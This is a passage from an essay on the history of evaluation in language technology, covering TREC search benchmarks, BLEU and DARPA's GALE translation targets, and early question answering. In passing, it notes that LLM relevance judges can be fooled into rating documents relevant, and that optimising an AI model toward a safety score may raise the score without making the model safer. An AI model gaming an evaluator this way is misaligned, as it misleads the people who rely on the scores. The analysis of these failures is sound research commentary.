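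The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless progress slowed. At 20% a year, effectiveness would have tripled in six years, but it only doubled, so most of the improvement probably came early.

Another system, Okapi, helps explain why. Okapi, from City University in London, did very badly at the first TREC. Its formula for weighting words ignored document length and how often a word occurred in a document, which is a serious weakness in a collection that mixes short abstracts with long government notices. Over the next two rounds the group developed new formulas, including BM25, which researchers still use as a standard point of comparison. The larger collection had exposed a fault, and the group changed what it was building, much as SRI did after MUC-3.

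Voorhees, in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*, attributes most of the gain to test collections that let researchers quickly measure the effect of a change. She adds that no single organisation could build an equally good test, because its own methods would bias which documents it selected. Voorhees works for NIST. SMART was also only one system, although she and Harman consider it representative. Nobody has a comparable series of scores for a group that worked without TREC's collections.

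In the next decade, by contrast, published scores for ad hoc search showed no upward trend. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores that researchers had published on TREC collections since 1998. A shorter version of the study, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers from two major conferences. Many of the papers reported significant improvements, yet results published in 2008 were often below the median of the systems that had entered TREC a decade earlier.

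The explanation is that many papers compared new methods with weak baselines. A baseline is the system that a new method has to beat. Suppose the best known system scores 0.30 on some collection. One group starts with a basic system that scores 0.20, adds related words to each query and reaches 0.23, a gain of 15%. A second group also starts at 0.20, favours documents in which the query words appear close together and reaches 0.22, a gain of 10%. Both gains can be statistically significant, and both groups can publish. If later groups also start at 0.20, researchers can report improvements every year while the best score stays at 0.30.

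These gains also may not carry over to a better system, which may already correct the same mistakes in another way. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues tested this in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016) by applying six methods for making search results more varied to 71 runs that groups had submitted to TREC. A significant gain over a weak system, or even over several, was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and some methods made strong systems worse.

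Strong baselines were easy to find. TREC's organisers published the best scores every year. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the 1998 ad hoc collection, beating all but four of the results from later years that Armstrong and colleagues found. But the 108 papers used 83 different versions of the test collections, often made by selecting or combining parts of them, so reviewers could not easily tell whether a score was good.

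Kharazmi and colleagues also found that some readers had concluded too much from the results. The best TREC scores often came from systems that used the full text of a topic, while many later papers used only its title. Among title-only results, later papers had beaten TREC's best title-only score more than once on every collection, and on some collections most of them had. Armstrong and colleagues themselves found continuing progress on one task from TREC's 2003 web search track. Ad hoc search had therefore not stopped improving altogether, but the gains were much smaller than the number of papers reporting improvements would suggest.

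Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five public search programs on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005 and used the results to compare the original entries from different years. They found no overall improvement in either the median or the best entries, so the end of the ad hoc task, which TREC last ran in 1999, cannot explain the lack of progress. Its end probably did make weak baselines more common, because researchers who used the old collections afterwards already had the answers and could choose which systems to compare with their own, whereas TREC had compared each entry with all the others. Most likely, TREC produced fast gains while researchers adapted their methods to large collections, and those methods then had little room for further improvement.

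### The missing user

Sparck Jones had noticed the plateau years earlier. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she judged that statistical search methods had matured at a level where 30–40% of the documents in a list of realistic length were relevant. Even intensive manual work on queries raised that to only about 50%. She thought researchers had become obsessed with percentage gains in average precision and should study what people do with search results.

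She illustrated the problem with someone who needs documents on modern laser printing technology. Only two documents are relevant: one about lasers, with a relevant paragraph on printing, and one about modern printing, with a very similar paragraph on lasers. One system returns the laser document at rank 5 and the printing document at rank 10. Another returns them in the opposite order. Both systems have an average precision of (1/5 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.20. But by rank 10 the person has already read one of the documents, so the other may add little, and what it adds depends on which came first. The person may also want something different after learning about printing from the first document. TREC's assessors judged documents outside any real search, so the scores could not reflect any of this.

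Harman had made this simplification on purpose. In 1993 she described TREC's imagined user as a "dedicated searcher" who would look at many documents and revise a query repeatedly, and she excluded interfaces and response times from the test. The main argument for her choice is that it makes the judgments reusable. If a document's relevance depended on what a person had just read, NIST would need new readers for every system's ranking, so Cornell's 49 comparisons would have required 49 user studies, and nobody could test a new system on an old collection.

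TREC's comparisons between systems also depend little on who judges the documents. When NIST had several people independently judge the same topics, they disagreed about individual documents, but the comparison between systems hardly changed. This does not show that people get more done with the system that scores best.

Sparck Jones accepted that controlled experiments were useful and that testing with users was very hard, but she objected to the balance of effort after nearly ten years of TREC. She was not impressed by its interactive track either, because the organisers had excluded real conditions such as the design of the display.

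Few groups wanted to do that kind of work. The interactive track ran from 1994 to 2002 and never drew more than 11 groups. In 1998 it had 8, while 42 entered the ad hoc task. Groups were willing to try new tasks when scoring took less work, and the question answering track attracted 20 in its first year. In the RTI survey, 26% of those who had used the interactive track's material called it very important, compared with 77% for the ad hoc task. Researchers will not necessarily take up a task that organisers add if each experiment requires volunteers and several weeks of work.

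Later tracks addressed parts of her criticism in ways that allowed automatic scoring. From 2002 to 2004, systems in the novelty track had to find relevant sentences that contained new information. The web track of 2009–11 scored systems on how well their results covered different aspects of a query, so a list that repeated the same facts about laser printing would score lower. A session track covered searches in which a person enters several related queries. These tracks represented users more realistically but involved few real users.

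### Whether old tests are fair to new methods

In December 2018 the computer scientist Jimmy Lin complained of "neural hype" in search research, partly because researchers were comparing neural networks with weak baselines. About a year later he took it back in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing rapid progress with deep learning. Neural systems can match a document to a topic even when the two use different words. This makes them a good test of pooling, because they may find relevant documents that older systems missed and NIST's assessors therefore never read.

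The penalty could be large. In the earlier example, System A scored 0.54 on a topic with four known relevant documents. A new system might find a fifth that no earlier system had found, rank it first, and put three of the known ones at ranks 2, 4 and 7. The official judgments would count the document at rank 1 as irrelevant, so the new system would score (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/7 + 0) / 4 = 0.36. If an assessor had read the fifth document, the new system would have scored 0.66 and System A only 0.43, so the incomplete pool reverses the order of the two systems.

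Researchers checked for this problem in the 1990s. Harman at NIST and Justin Zobel in Melbourne found that the pools had missed some relevant documents, mostly on topics that had many. NIST responded by choosing narrower topics. Neither researcher found that the gaps favoured particular systems, and Zobel showed that the judgments were fair even to systems that had not contributed to the pool. But these systems all dated from the same period, and a new kind might behave differently. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) found that neural systems tended to place more relevant documents near the top of their lists than traditional systems did. A pool built only from traditional systems could therefore leave out documents for which neural systems deserve credit.

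In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin had TREC assessors judge new pools for the 1999 ad hoc collection. The pools included results from three neural systems, two BM25 systems and the original entries that had not contributed to the first pools. The researchers then ranked all the systems with the old judgments and again with the expanded ones. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.99, which means that fewer than one pair of systems in 200 changed order.

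This is strong evidence for that collection, although it covers only three neural systems. The original pools were deep and drew on many kinds of system, including effective runs in which people had worked on the queries by hand. Those people could presumably recognise relevant documents that lacked the expected words. A sponsor who saves money with shallow pools from a few similar systems cannot count on the same result, and the bias may go unnoticed until after it has given a new method a low score.

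### Language models as judges

Judging which documents are relevant is the expensive part of TREC. With 50 topics and about 1,500 documents for each, assessors must make some 75,000 decisions for a single task. A language model can make these decisions quickly when given a topic and a document. Search researchers have argued since at least 2023 about whether to use language models for this.

Supporters of using language models to judge relevance can point to evidence from a major commercial search engine. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), despite its title, reports that researchers who tried the method there found the model's judgments more accurate than those of any outside labeller. Because model judgments are cheap, an organiser could also fill the gaps in old pools by having a model judge every document that a new system returned, instead of counting the unread ones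 as irrelevant.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) gives arguments for and against using language models to judge relevance. Its main objection is that relevance ultimately means usefulness to a person, and a model's judgments might differ systematically from people's. It also raises a problem of circularity. A competitor that ranks documents with the same model used to judge them will get a nearly perfect score whether or not the model is right. Another system will score lower if it finds a relevant document that the model does not recognise. The test then measures agreement with the model, so it cannot show that a system is better than the model.

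Choosing a judge model that needs too much computation to run in a search engine does not remove the circularity, because developers can have such a model reorder only the top few documents. Giving the judge information that the competitors lack may work better. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* accepts that a model which has seen human judgments on the test topics may provide a useful measurement. A model that relies on its general knowledge may be only another search system, and comparing two search systems does not show which is right.

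Language models have improved a great deal since researchers made these arguments. Better models should make fewer mistakes as judges, but developers can also build them into their search systems, so the circularity remains. Recent rounds of TREC have included a track in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search system finds, so the same kind of model can both write the answers and judge them.

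Researchers have started to evaluate the judges as well. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) proposes that a model assess relevance by explicit criteria, and its team entered LLMJudge, a shared competition for model judges. It cites Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), who showed that models can be fooled into labelling a document as relevant. A developer whose system is scored by such a judge could exploit that weakness, even by accident, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. An organiser would still need people to read some of the documents to detect this.

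## Tests of metrics and contracts tied to scores: machine translation under DARPA

Search researchers could reuse NIST's relevance judgments for decades, because a new system mostly returned documents that an assessor had already read. Translation researchers couldn't do this, because a sentence has many correct translations and a program rarely produces exactly the one that somebody has already judged. In 1992 DARPA therefore had people assess the translation systems it was funding, as *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes. Readers took comprehension tests on the output, and a panel for each language judged how faithful the translations were. The systems differed radically in the languages they handled, the theory behind them and their intended uses.

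Ten years later the field had an automatic measure, BLEU, and developers were adjusting their systems to raise their BLEU scores. In 2005 DARPA started GALE, which required three teams to reach a target translation score every year or risk losing their contracts. No other language programme tied funding to a score so openly. But the contracts used a different measure from BLEU, and most researchers outside GALE kept working to raise their BLEU scores.

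### How BLEU works

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and two colleagues at IBM argued that evaluation was holding translation research back. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped, but a human evaluation could take weeks or months. The researchers' measure, developed with some support from DARPA, compares a system's output with one or more professional translations, called references.

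The comparison uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, a program calculates precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It counts each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. Without that limit, an output consisting of "the" seven times would have perfect single-word precision against "The cat is on the mat", instead of 2/7.

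Precision alone would still favour very short outputs. The usual remedy is recall, but recall makes little sense when several references use different words for the same thing, because a system could then gain by printing all the synonyms. BLEU has a brevity penalty (BP) instead:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions, c is the length of the output and r is the reference length closest to c.

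Suppose the reference translation is "the army released ten prisoners near the border on Sunday" and a system produces "the army released ten prisoners at the border Sunday".

| Length of n-gram | Number in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 2 words | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 3 words | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 words | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The output has nine words and the reference ten, so BP is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.89. The score is 0.89 × (0.89 × 0.63 × 0.43 × 0.33)^(1/4) = 0.47. If another system printed "the army killed ten prisoners near the border on Sunday", it would have one wrong word and the right length, and it would score 0.71.

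Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would often misjudge single sentences. They claimed only that it agreed with people over a whole test set, where these errors should cancel out. To check, they used BLEU to score three commercial systems and two human translators on 500 sentences of Chinese news. Ten English speakers and ten Chinese speakers living in the United States rated translations of some of the same sentences. BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

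These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They rest on five points, and both human translators scored more than twice as high as the best machine, so almost any sensible measure would have correlated well. BLEU also ranked two similar machines, with scores of 0.083 and 0.093, in the same order as the judges did, which is more informative. NIST accepted this evidence and used BLEU as its main measure in DARPA's translation evaluations from 2002 to 2005, according to *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006).

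### Tuning a system to the metric

*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) made the BLEU metric part of training, whereas a laboratory that checks its BLEU score every evening is using BLEU as a test.

A statistical system of that period generated many candidate translations and chose the one with the highest weighted sum of features:

score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + λ₃h₃ + …

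One feature might measure how probable it is that the English phrases translate the foreign ones, and another how probable the English word sequence is by itself. The weights, λ, determine how much each feature counts. Researchers had been choosing them by a probability criterion that took no account of how anyone would score the output. Och's method chooses them by the evaluation metric:

1. The system translates a set of development sentences and keeps a list of its best candidates for each.
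2. A program searches for the weights that would put the candidates with the best overall BLEU score at the top of the lists.
3. The system translates the sentences again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats the search until the score stops improving.

Suppose candidate A scores −4 on the translation feature and −6 on the English feature, while candidate B scores −6 and −3. With equal weights, B has the higher total, −9 to −10. If the translation feature counts double, A has the higher total, −14 to −15. If A shares more n-grams with the reference, the program will choose the doubled weight, whether or not A is the better translation. Training an AI model towards a safety score likewise favors changes that raise the score, whether or not they make the model safer.

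BBN's tuned systems responded even to a detail of the BLEU formula that nobody had meant as guidance to developers. IBM's and NIST's versions of BLEU differed slightly in the brevity penalty when a sentence had several references. Makhoul (2010), in *AGILE*, the report of the BBN-led team in GALE, says that systems tuned to NIST's version produced shorter translations than those tuned to IBM's. The team's systems already tended to drop important words, so BBN tried IBM's version and found that people had slightly less to correct in the output.

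Och's method could handle only tens of features, which limited how far a system could adapt to the metric. By 2009 the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in California, another member of BBN's team, was using a method that adjusted tens of thousands of weights and raised BLEU scores on Chinese by 1.1 to 1.5 points out of 100.

He and Way (2009), in *Improving the objective function in minimum error rate training*, found that tuning a system to a metric such as BLEU did not always give the best score on that same metric. Not every group tuned this way, either. At IBM, where BLEU came from, one group built a translation model without tuning it to any quality metric. Roukos (2006), in *Rosetta*, a presentation of IBM's work for GALE, reports that this model scored 50.0 on NIST's 2005 test, compared with 49.1 for the older IBM system.

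### Equal scores for unequal translations

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, partly because a translation can be reordered in many ways without lowering its score. One system in NIST's 2005 evaluation translated an Arabic sentence as "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." Counting punctuation, this output has 18 items and 10 two-word matches with the reference translations. Splitting it wherever two neighbouring items do not form a match gives 8 pieces, which can be rearranged without losing any matches. At least 8!, or 40,320, orderings therefore score no lower, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". For some sentences in the 2005 evaluation, the number of such orderings exceeded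 10⁷³.

No system would produce most of these, and the number falls as translations improve. But the calculation shows how little BLEU constrains word order. BLEU also gives no credit for synonyms that aren't in the references. In the reference for another sentence, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference. One system's translation said he "will not attend", and the judges rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Another system's translation had a similar number of matches but left out the boycott, and the judges gave it 2s and 3s.

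The paper's best-known evidence comes from the full 2005 Arabic ranking, in which the entry that human judges ranked first was sixth of seven by BLEU. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations conveyed when this entry was included, and 87% when it was left out. However, the entry was not fully automatic, because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among alternative phrases and edited the result. Callison-Burch had also written its system description for NIST, so he had a stake in how it ranked. This case shows that BLEU could badly underrate edited text, but it is weak evidence about how BLEU treated rival kinds of software.

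Callison-Burch and colleagues compared three automatic systems on French debates from the European Parliament. They trained one statistical system on about 15 million words per language and another on 1/64 of that. They chose the smaller system because its BLEU score was just above that of Systran, a commercial rule-based system. Three judges then rated translations of 300 sentences. The judges rated Systran far higher than one would expect from its BLEU score.

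This is good evidence against using BLEU to compare a statistical system with a rule-based one, though the reason is less clear. Unlike Systran, the statistical systems had learned from translations from the same Parliament as the references, so they would have picked up its habitual phrases. Some of Systran's disadvantage may therefore come from the choice of test material, the problem Church had raised about speech recognition.

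It is harder to say whether BLEU drove researchers away from rules. In sharp contrast to 1992, the six automatic systems in the 2005 Arabic evaluation were all statistical systems of the same basic type, trained on the same data, and developers had tuned most of them to BLEU. But IBM had proposed statistical translation in 1988, long before BLEU, and by 2005 researchers had much more translated text to train systems on. BLEU cannot have started the move to statistics, though it may well have made that move harder to reverse. Callison-Burch and colleagues point to published attempts to use grammar and word senses that had failed to raise BLEU scores, and suggest that some were worth re-evaluating with human judges. Some researchers may have given up such work, or never begun it, because of BLEU, but how many is unknown.

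### GALE's targets and its measure

DARPA shared some of these doubts. Olive, who managed GALE, called BLEU a great tool for research when scores were between 20 and 50 out of 100. But he told researchers in 2006 that it was insensitive to accuracy and comprehensibility, and that it favoured statistical systems. The last point mattered because he expected teams to need both statistics and linguistic rules to reach his targets.

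| | DARPA's estimate of accuracy before GALE | First-year target | Fifth-year goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Chinese text | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| Arabic and Chinese speech | 35% | 65% | 95% |

The new measure depends on human editors. An editor who sees a system's output beside a good human translation makes the fewest changes that will give the output the same meaning in understandable English. Each word that the editor inserts, deletes or replaces counts as one error, and moving a phrase of any length also counts as one. Accuracy is then

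1 − (errors / words)

In the programme's own example, a statement claimed an assassination for "your brothers in the military wing of the Al-Qaeda Jihad Organization" in Mesopotamia. The system wrote "the military wing to regulate Al Jihad base in the country". It had translated the name al-Qaeda, which means "the base", as an ordinary word. It also turned the city of Baquba into "the city of penalty". The editor's corrections came to 11 errors in 33 words, so the accuracy was 1 − 11/33, or 67%. A reader of this translation would have learned that someone had been assassinated, but not where, or that al-Qaeda was responsible. The measure counted a wrong city the same as a wrong article, although Olive listed a weighted version as an alternative.

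NIST tested the measure on Chinese news before the first evaluation. Przybocki and colleagues found that its correlation with careful human judgments of meaning averaged 0.83, compared with 0.76 for BLEU. They describe the difference as suggestive. The editors were volunteers and worked on output from only two systems.

The new measure was slow. GALE's first evaluation had eight conditions (four kinds of material in two languages) of about 10,000 words each, so the three teams produced about 240,000 words in total. Most of NIST's editors managed about 800 words an hour, so a single pass would take 300 hours. A team could not run such a test every night, let alone use it inside Och's procedure, which scores huge numbers of candidates.

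Teams therefore continued to tune their systems with automatic measures, usually BLEU or a count of edits against an existing reference. BBN's team often combined the two. The University of Maryland, a member of that team, tried to imitate the human editors by rewriting reference translations to resemble the system's output. BLEU still influenced what the systems learned, even though DARPA had replaced it in the contracts.

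### How far the editors determined the score

A go/no-go target needs a stable measure, and this one varied with who did the editing. When five people in an earlier NIST trial edited the same Arabic translations, the measured error rates ranged from 25% to 28% for the best of three systems and from 41% to 51% for the worst.

GALE's organisers dealt with this by having several people edit each text and using the lowest count for each segment, because the measure is supposed to be the minimum number of edits. But this makes the result depend on how hard people look for a correction with fewer edits. In figures that Roukos presented for IBM's Arabic news translations, the error rate fell from 21.2% after the first round of editing to 19.8% after the second and 16.5% in the final version, although IBM's system had not changed.

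Teams also could not reproduce the official scores in-house. IBM's own staff edited translations of 18 Arabic documents and found an error rate of about 33% for IBM's system, while the official editors had found 19%. The in-house editors were about equally harsh on the other two teams, so IBM could still have used their results to compare systems, but not to predict whether a system would pass.

DARPA planned to have editors in later years correct some of the same faulty translations again, so that the organisers could tell whether the editing had become more lenient. Without such a check, a sponsor could mistake more skilful editing for better translation.

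### Which targets the teams met

Bergstein (2006), who covered the first year for the Associated Press, reported that the teams largely met the targets. BBN's team scored 75.3% on Arabic text and 75.2% on Chinese text, against a target of 75%, and 69.4% on Arabic speech and 67.1% on Chinese speech, against a target of 65%. IBM did better than BBN on Arabic text, and SRI did better on Mandarin. The margins on text were far smaller than the effect of an extra round of editing, so a pass is weak evidence that a system had reached the standard. The test also ran on the honour system. Each team received the material in June, translated it on its own computers and sent back the results.

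DARPA took three months to announce its decision, and by then the teams had already started work on the second year in case they were kept on. Olive and DARPA's director decided that all three teams had made enough progress to continue.

From the second year, DARPA made the test harder by requiring teams to reach the target accuracy on a large share of the documents instead of on average. In the third year, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*, the targets for speech were 85% accuracy on 85% of the Arabic material and 80% accuracy on 80% of the Mandarin.

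Suppose one system translates eight documents at 81% accuracy and two at 40%. It meets the Mandarin target, although its average is 73%. Another system translates all ten at 79% and misses the target. DARPA had a sensible reason for the rule, since an analyst with one unreadable document gets no benefit from the good ones. But the rule gives a team no credit for improving a document that stays below the threshold or was already above it.

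BBN met its goals for news text and news broadcasts in the first two years, but its Chinese work seems to have been in some difficulty. DARPA gave the company $13 million in January of the third year to continue with Arabic, and separately gave it another $5 million for Chinese. BBN's team also took an extra Chinese "retest" between the second and third annual evaluations, which looks like a second chance.

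In the third evaluation, BBN's team met all four Arabic targets. In Chinese it met the target for web text and narrowly missed those for newswire, news broadcasts and broadcast conversation. Makhoul reports that these were the best results of any team in both languages. If so, no team met all the Chinese targets.

Even so, DARPA did not end the programme. Makhoul's report already included plans for a fourth phase, and UPI reported in July 2009 that BBN had received another $14 million for Arabic. All three teams were still taking part in the third year, so at least until then a missed target did not automatically cost a team its place. DARPA's decisions after the later rounds are less well documented. The goal of 95% accuracy after five years was probably out of reach, since after three years the best team could not get 80% accuracy on 80% of Mandarin speech.

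### What the contracts changed

The threat seems to have made people work harder, even if DARPA was reluctant to carry it out. Before the first evaluation, Makhoul told a reporter that elimination would be "unthinkable", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*. One of his colleagues said that many of the team answered e-mail at three in the morning. There is also some evidence that the threat changed what the teams built.

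The contracts encouraged teams to pool systems. When DARPA announced GALE, BBN, IBM and SRI rushed to sign up university laboratories, and each then had to combine the work of many groups into one entry. BBN's team included Cambridge, Edinburgh, MIT and the company Sakhr Software, which had a rule-based system for Arabic. In the third year the team translated Arabic text with Sakhr's system and then used BBN's statistical system to correct the English. Adding this chain to the combined entry raised BLEU by more than a point on news and web text, although the combination already included both systems separately. A rule-based system had found a place in a leading entry, as Olive had hoped, but by raising BLEU, the measure he thought was biased against such systems. The statistical correction had presumably made Sakhr's English more like the reference translations.

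DARPA also judged speech translation by its English output, so word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition for twenty years, was no longer the final goal. BBN experimented with a version of word error rate that penalised dropped words more heavily, because a translation system cannot translate a word that the recogniser has left out. The gains were modest, but the change followed directly from how DARPA had defined the task.

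Missed targets also influenced the next year's plans. BBN's researchers studied the documents that had missed the third-year targets, listed the most common causes of error, and decided to put special effort into Chinese and to work on dropped words and sentence structure. The targets affected how much research BBN did on Chinese but did not start it, since the company had been working on the language since the late 1990s.

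After the first year, IBM wanted at least ten hours of training speech from every station, because its speech recogniser had done badly on broadcasts from LBC, a Lebanese station that barely featured in its data. That would have improved its test scores, but it would have helped analysts much less if they needed to follow a station that was not in the test.

The pass mark gave teams an incentive to work only on documents just below it and neglect the hopeless ones, but there is no good evidence that any team did this. Roukos plotted IBM's documents against the thresholds for three successive years and tried to predict from automatic scores which would pass. But the predictions for a single news text were typically off by five or six percentage points, so a team that wanted to target borderline documents would have had trouble finding them. IBM estimated that it would need development sets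 of 1,000 documents for each condition to be confident of passing. BBN's error analysis, as Makhoul describes it, covered documents that had failed and was not limited to near misses.

### Scores and usefulness

DARPA chose the edit-based measure partly because earlier studies had estimated how few errors a translation must have for soldiers to use it directly. Most evaluations had no comparable evidence linking scores to practical use. NIST warned in a disclaimer to its 2005 translation results that they did not indicate how well the systems would perform in applications. Belz quoted the disclaimer in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (2009) and complained that language researchers had achieved "comparability at the price of diversity" in their evaluation methods.

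Belz mainly objects that the usual way of checking a metric is circular. Researchers accept an automatic metric only if it agrees with human ratings, but they never test the ratings. Ratings don't always reflect usefulness. In one experiment she cites, doctors preferred graphs of medical data to written descriptions but made better diagnoses from the text. Her objection also applies to GALE's editors, who compared each translation with a reference instead of trying to use the translation.

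Olive had considered a test closer to what she wanted, in which people would read machine translations and answer questions about them, such as why an Egyptian actress had changed her travel plans. He thought edit counts would be the better measure at 90–95% accuracy, because readers can guess past a few errors and still answer correctly. That argument is reasonable for a programme that expected to reach 95%, but weaker at the accuracy the teams actually had.

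Translations can also be useful well below that level. Olive gave the example of US Central Command, which in May 2005 ran 5,000 Arabic documents a week through BBN's software and sent only 300 to human translators. At about 55% accuracy, the software was good enough to show which documents deserved a closer look. MIT Lincoln Laboratory credits GALE with developing media-monitoring systems that translate Arabic and Chinese broadcasts. But Olive dates the first installation of BBN's system to May 2004, before GALE began, so the programme may have improved such systems but did not originate them.

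### BLEU after GALE

DARPA kept the edit-based measure for GALE's successor, BOLT, which ran from 2011 to 2015 and covered informal material such as chat and messages. NIST chose about 20,000 words in each language for human editing from a test set of about 200,000, which it kept secret throughout the programme. It also planned to release some of the editors' corrections so that teams could study their systems' errors.

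Researchers in general did not follow DARPA in moving away from BLEU. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reports that Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. They found that 98.8% reported BLEU scores and 74.3% used no other metric. By then DARPA had been judging its main translation contractors by another measure for years, and critics had been publishing evidence against BLEU for just as long.

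Cost is the most likely reason. Anyone could calculate BLEU in seconds on any test set with a reference translation and compare the result with earlier papers. An edit-based score required trained people and a budget. BLEU got its start through government support and NIST's evaluations, but its use no longer depended on either. This suggests that a sponsor hoping to steer a field may have more influence with a free metric that researchers can run every hour than with a better one that the sponsor applies once a year.

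### Metrics that learn from human judges

BLEU has since lost its leading position to metrics that are themselves neural networks. The translation company Translated calls COMET the most popular of these in *MT Quality Evaluation in the Age of LLM-Based MT*. COMET's developers trained it on people's ratings of earlier translations. It takes the original sentence, the system's output and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. Unlike BLEU, it can therefore recognise that "will not attend" means much the same as "would boycott".

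The evaluation campaigns helped make this possible by producing large collections of translations with human judgments. GALE's translations provided some of the material for NIST's 2008 and 2010 competitions for new metrics. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *GALE MetricsMaTr 2008 and 2010 Evaluation data* includes people's ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how much meaning each translation conveyed.

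Developers now use learned metrics to select translations as well as to score them. In a method called reranking, a system writes several translations, a metric scores each one without a reference translation, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Och's procedure used a metric only while developers were setting the weights, but in reranking the metric runs as part of the system and affects every translation a user sees.

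*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* tested this on whole documents, with both large language models and specialised translation systems. The researchers selected translations with one learned metric, SLIDE, and measured the results with another, BLEURT-20. Choosing between two candidates raised the BLEURT-20 score by 2.0 points, and choosing among 32 raised it by 5.1. When a large language model rated the candidates instead, the gains were 1.6 and 4.3 points. For the longest documents, choosing among 32 candidates raised the score by only 2.3 points with SLIDE and 1.4 with the language model.

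Using a second metric to check the first is better than letting a system choose and grade translations by the same one, which would repeat the circularity that worries search researchers about model judges. But it may not be enough, because learned metrics are often trained on overlapping collections of human ratings and may make the same mistakes. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 32 candidates also tends to pick translations that the metric overrates. Without human readers, it is uncertain how much of a five-point gain comes from this. According to Translated, experts still generally trust linguists who do not know which system produced a translation more than any automatic score, particularly when comparing different systems. Translated sells translation services, so it has some interest in that view, but the history of BLEU supports it.

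## One capability followed through: question answering under TREC and AQUAINT

GALE's managers could show a contractor a correct translation, but what the intelligence agencies wanted from question answering was harder to define. They wanted an analyst to be able to ask, for example, whether two suspected terrorist groups were in contact, and a computer to search many sources, weigh conflicting reports and write a reply. The agencies had a research plan, a funded programme from 2001 and a TREC track in which to test the results. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, came partly out of this work, but it answered trivia questions rather than the kind an analyst would ask.

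### What the analysts wanted

*Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering* (Burger, Cardie and colleagues, 2003) set out the plan. Its five-year schedule starts with TREC's 2001 round, although the paper is dated 2003. One of its 19 authors worked for the CIA and another, Ellen Voorhees, ran the track at NIST. Others came from IBM, BBN and Southern Methodist University, all of which had question answering teams. As with the speech tests and MUC, the people who would take the tests helped to plan them.

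They divided questioners into four levels, from the casual questioner to the professional analyst, and illustrated the levels with questions about Elián González, a Cuban boy in a custody dispute in 2000. A casual questioner asks why he left the United States. An analyst asks how the Cuban community there reacted to the decision about him, and expects the answer to cover the statements, actions and plans of community leaders, his Miami relatives and their lawyers. That answer has to be drawn from several documents, and good analysts would write it differently.

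Even a question whose answer is a number can require reasoning. In an invented example, one report says that a bomb killed two people in Fredonia on Monday, and another says that terrorists murdered a family with a small child there on Friday. To answer that five people died that week, a system has to determine that the events are separate and infer that the family had three members.

Burger and colleagues also wrote that for users, "incorrect answers are worse than no answers". The scoring in the track's first years did not follow this principle.

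### Starting with facts

The question answering track began in 1999 with short factual questions. According to Burger and colleagues, the organisers kept the task simple because that was the only way to get the research going. People can judge an answer to "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?" as right or wrong, whereas an answer about the reaction of Cuban Americans might deserve partial credit, and nobody had agreed on how to award it.

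NIST supplied 200 questions and about 500,000 documents, and guaranteed that the documents contained the answers. For each question, a system could return five short pieces of text in order of preference. NIST scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, or 0 if all five were wrong, and then averaged the scores over all the questions. For example, if a system answered three questions, with its first correct answer at rank 1 for one, at rank 3 for another, and no correct answer for the last, it would score (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.44.

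A wrong guess therefore lowered a system's score only if it pushed a right one down the list. Suppose a cautious system answers five of ten questions, all correctly, and gives no answer to the rest. It scores 0.50. A bolder system is right at the first attempt on four questions, right at the second on three more, and always wrong on the other three. It scores higher, at (4 + 3 × 1/2) / 10 = 0.55, even though its first answer is wrong on six of the ten questions and an analyst might well prefer the cautious system.

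Most teams arrived at much the same design. Given "Who was the second person on the moon?", a typical system would:

1. classify the question as one that needs a person's name;
2. turn its words into a search query and retrieve passages likely to contain the answer;
3. use named entity recognition to find the people in those passages;
4. rank the names, for instance by how close they are to words from the question.

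In the passage "Buzz Aldrin followed Neil Armstrong onto the moon", both names are of the right type and near the right words. A system has to account for what "followed" implies to choose between them, but a system allowed five guesses could return both and score at least a half.

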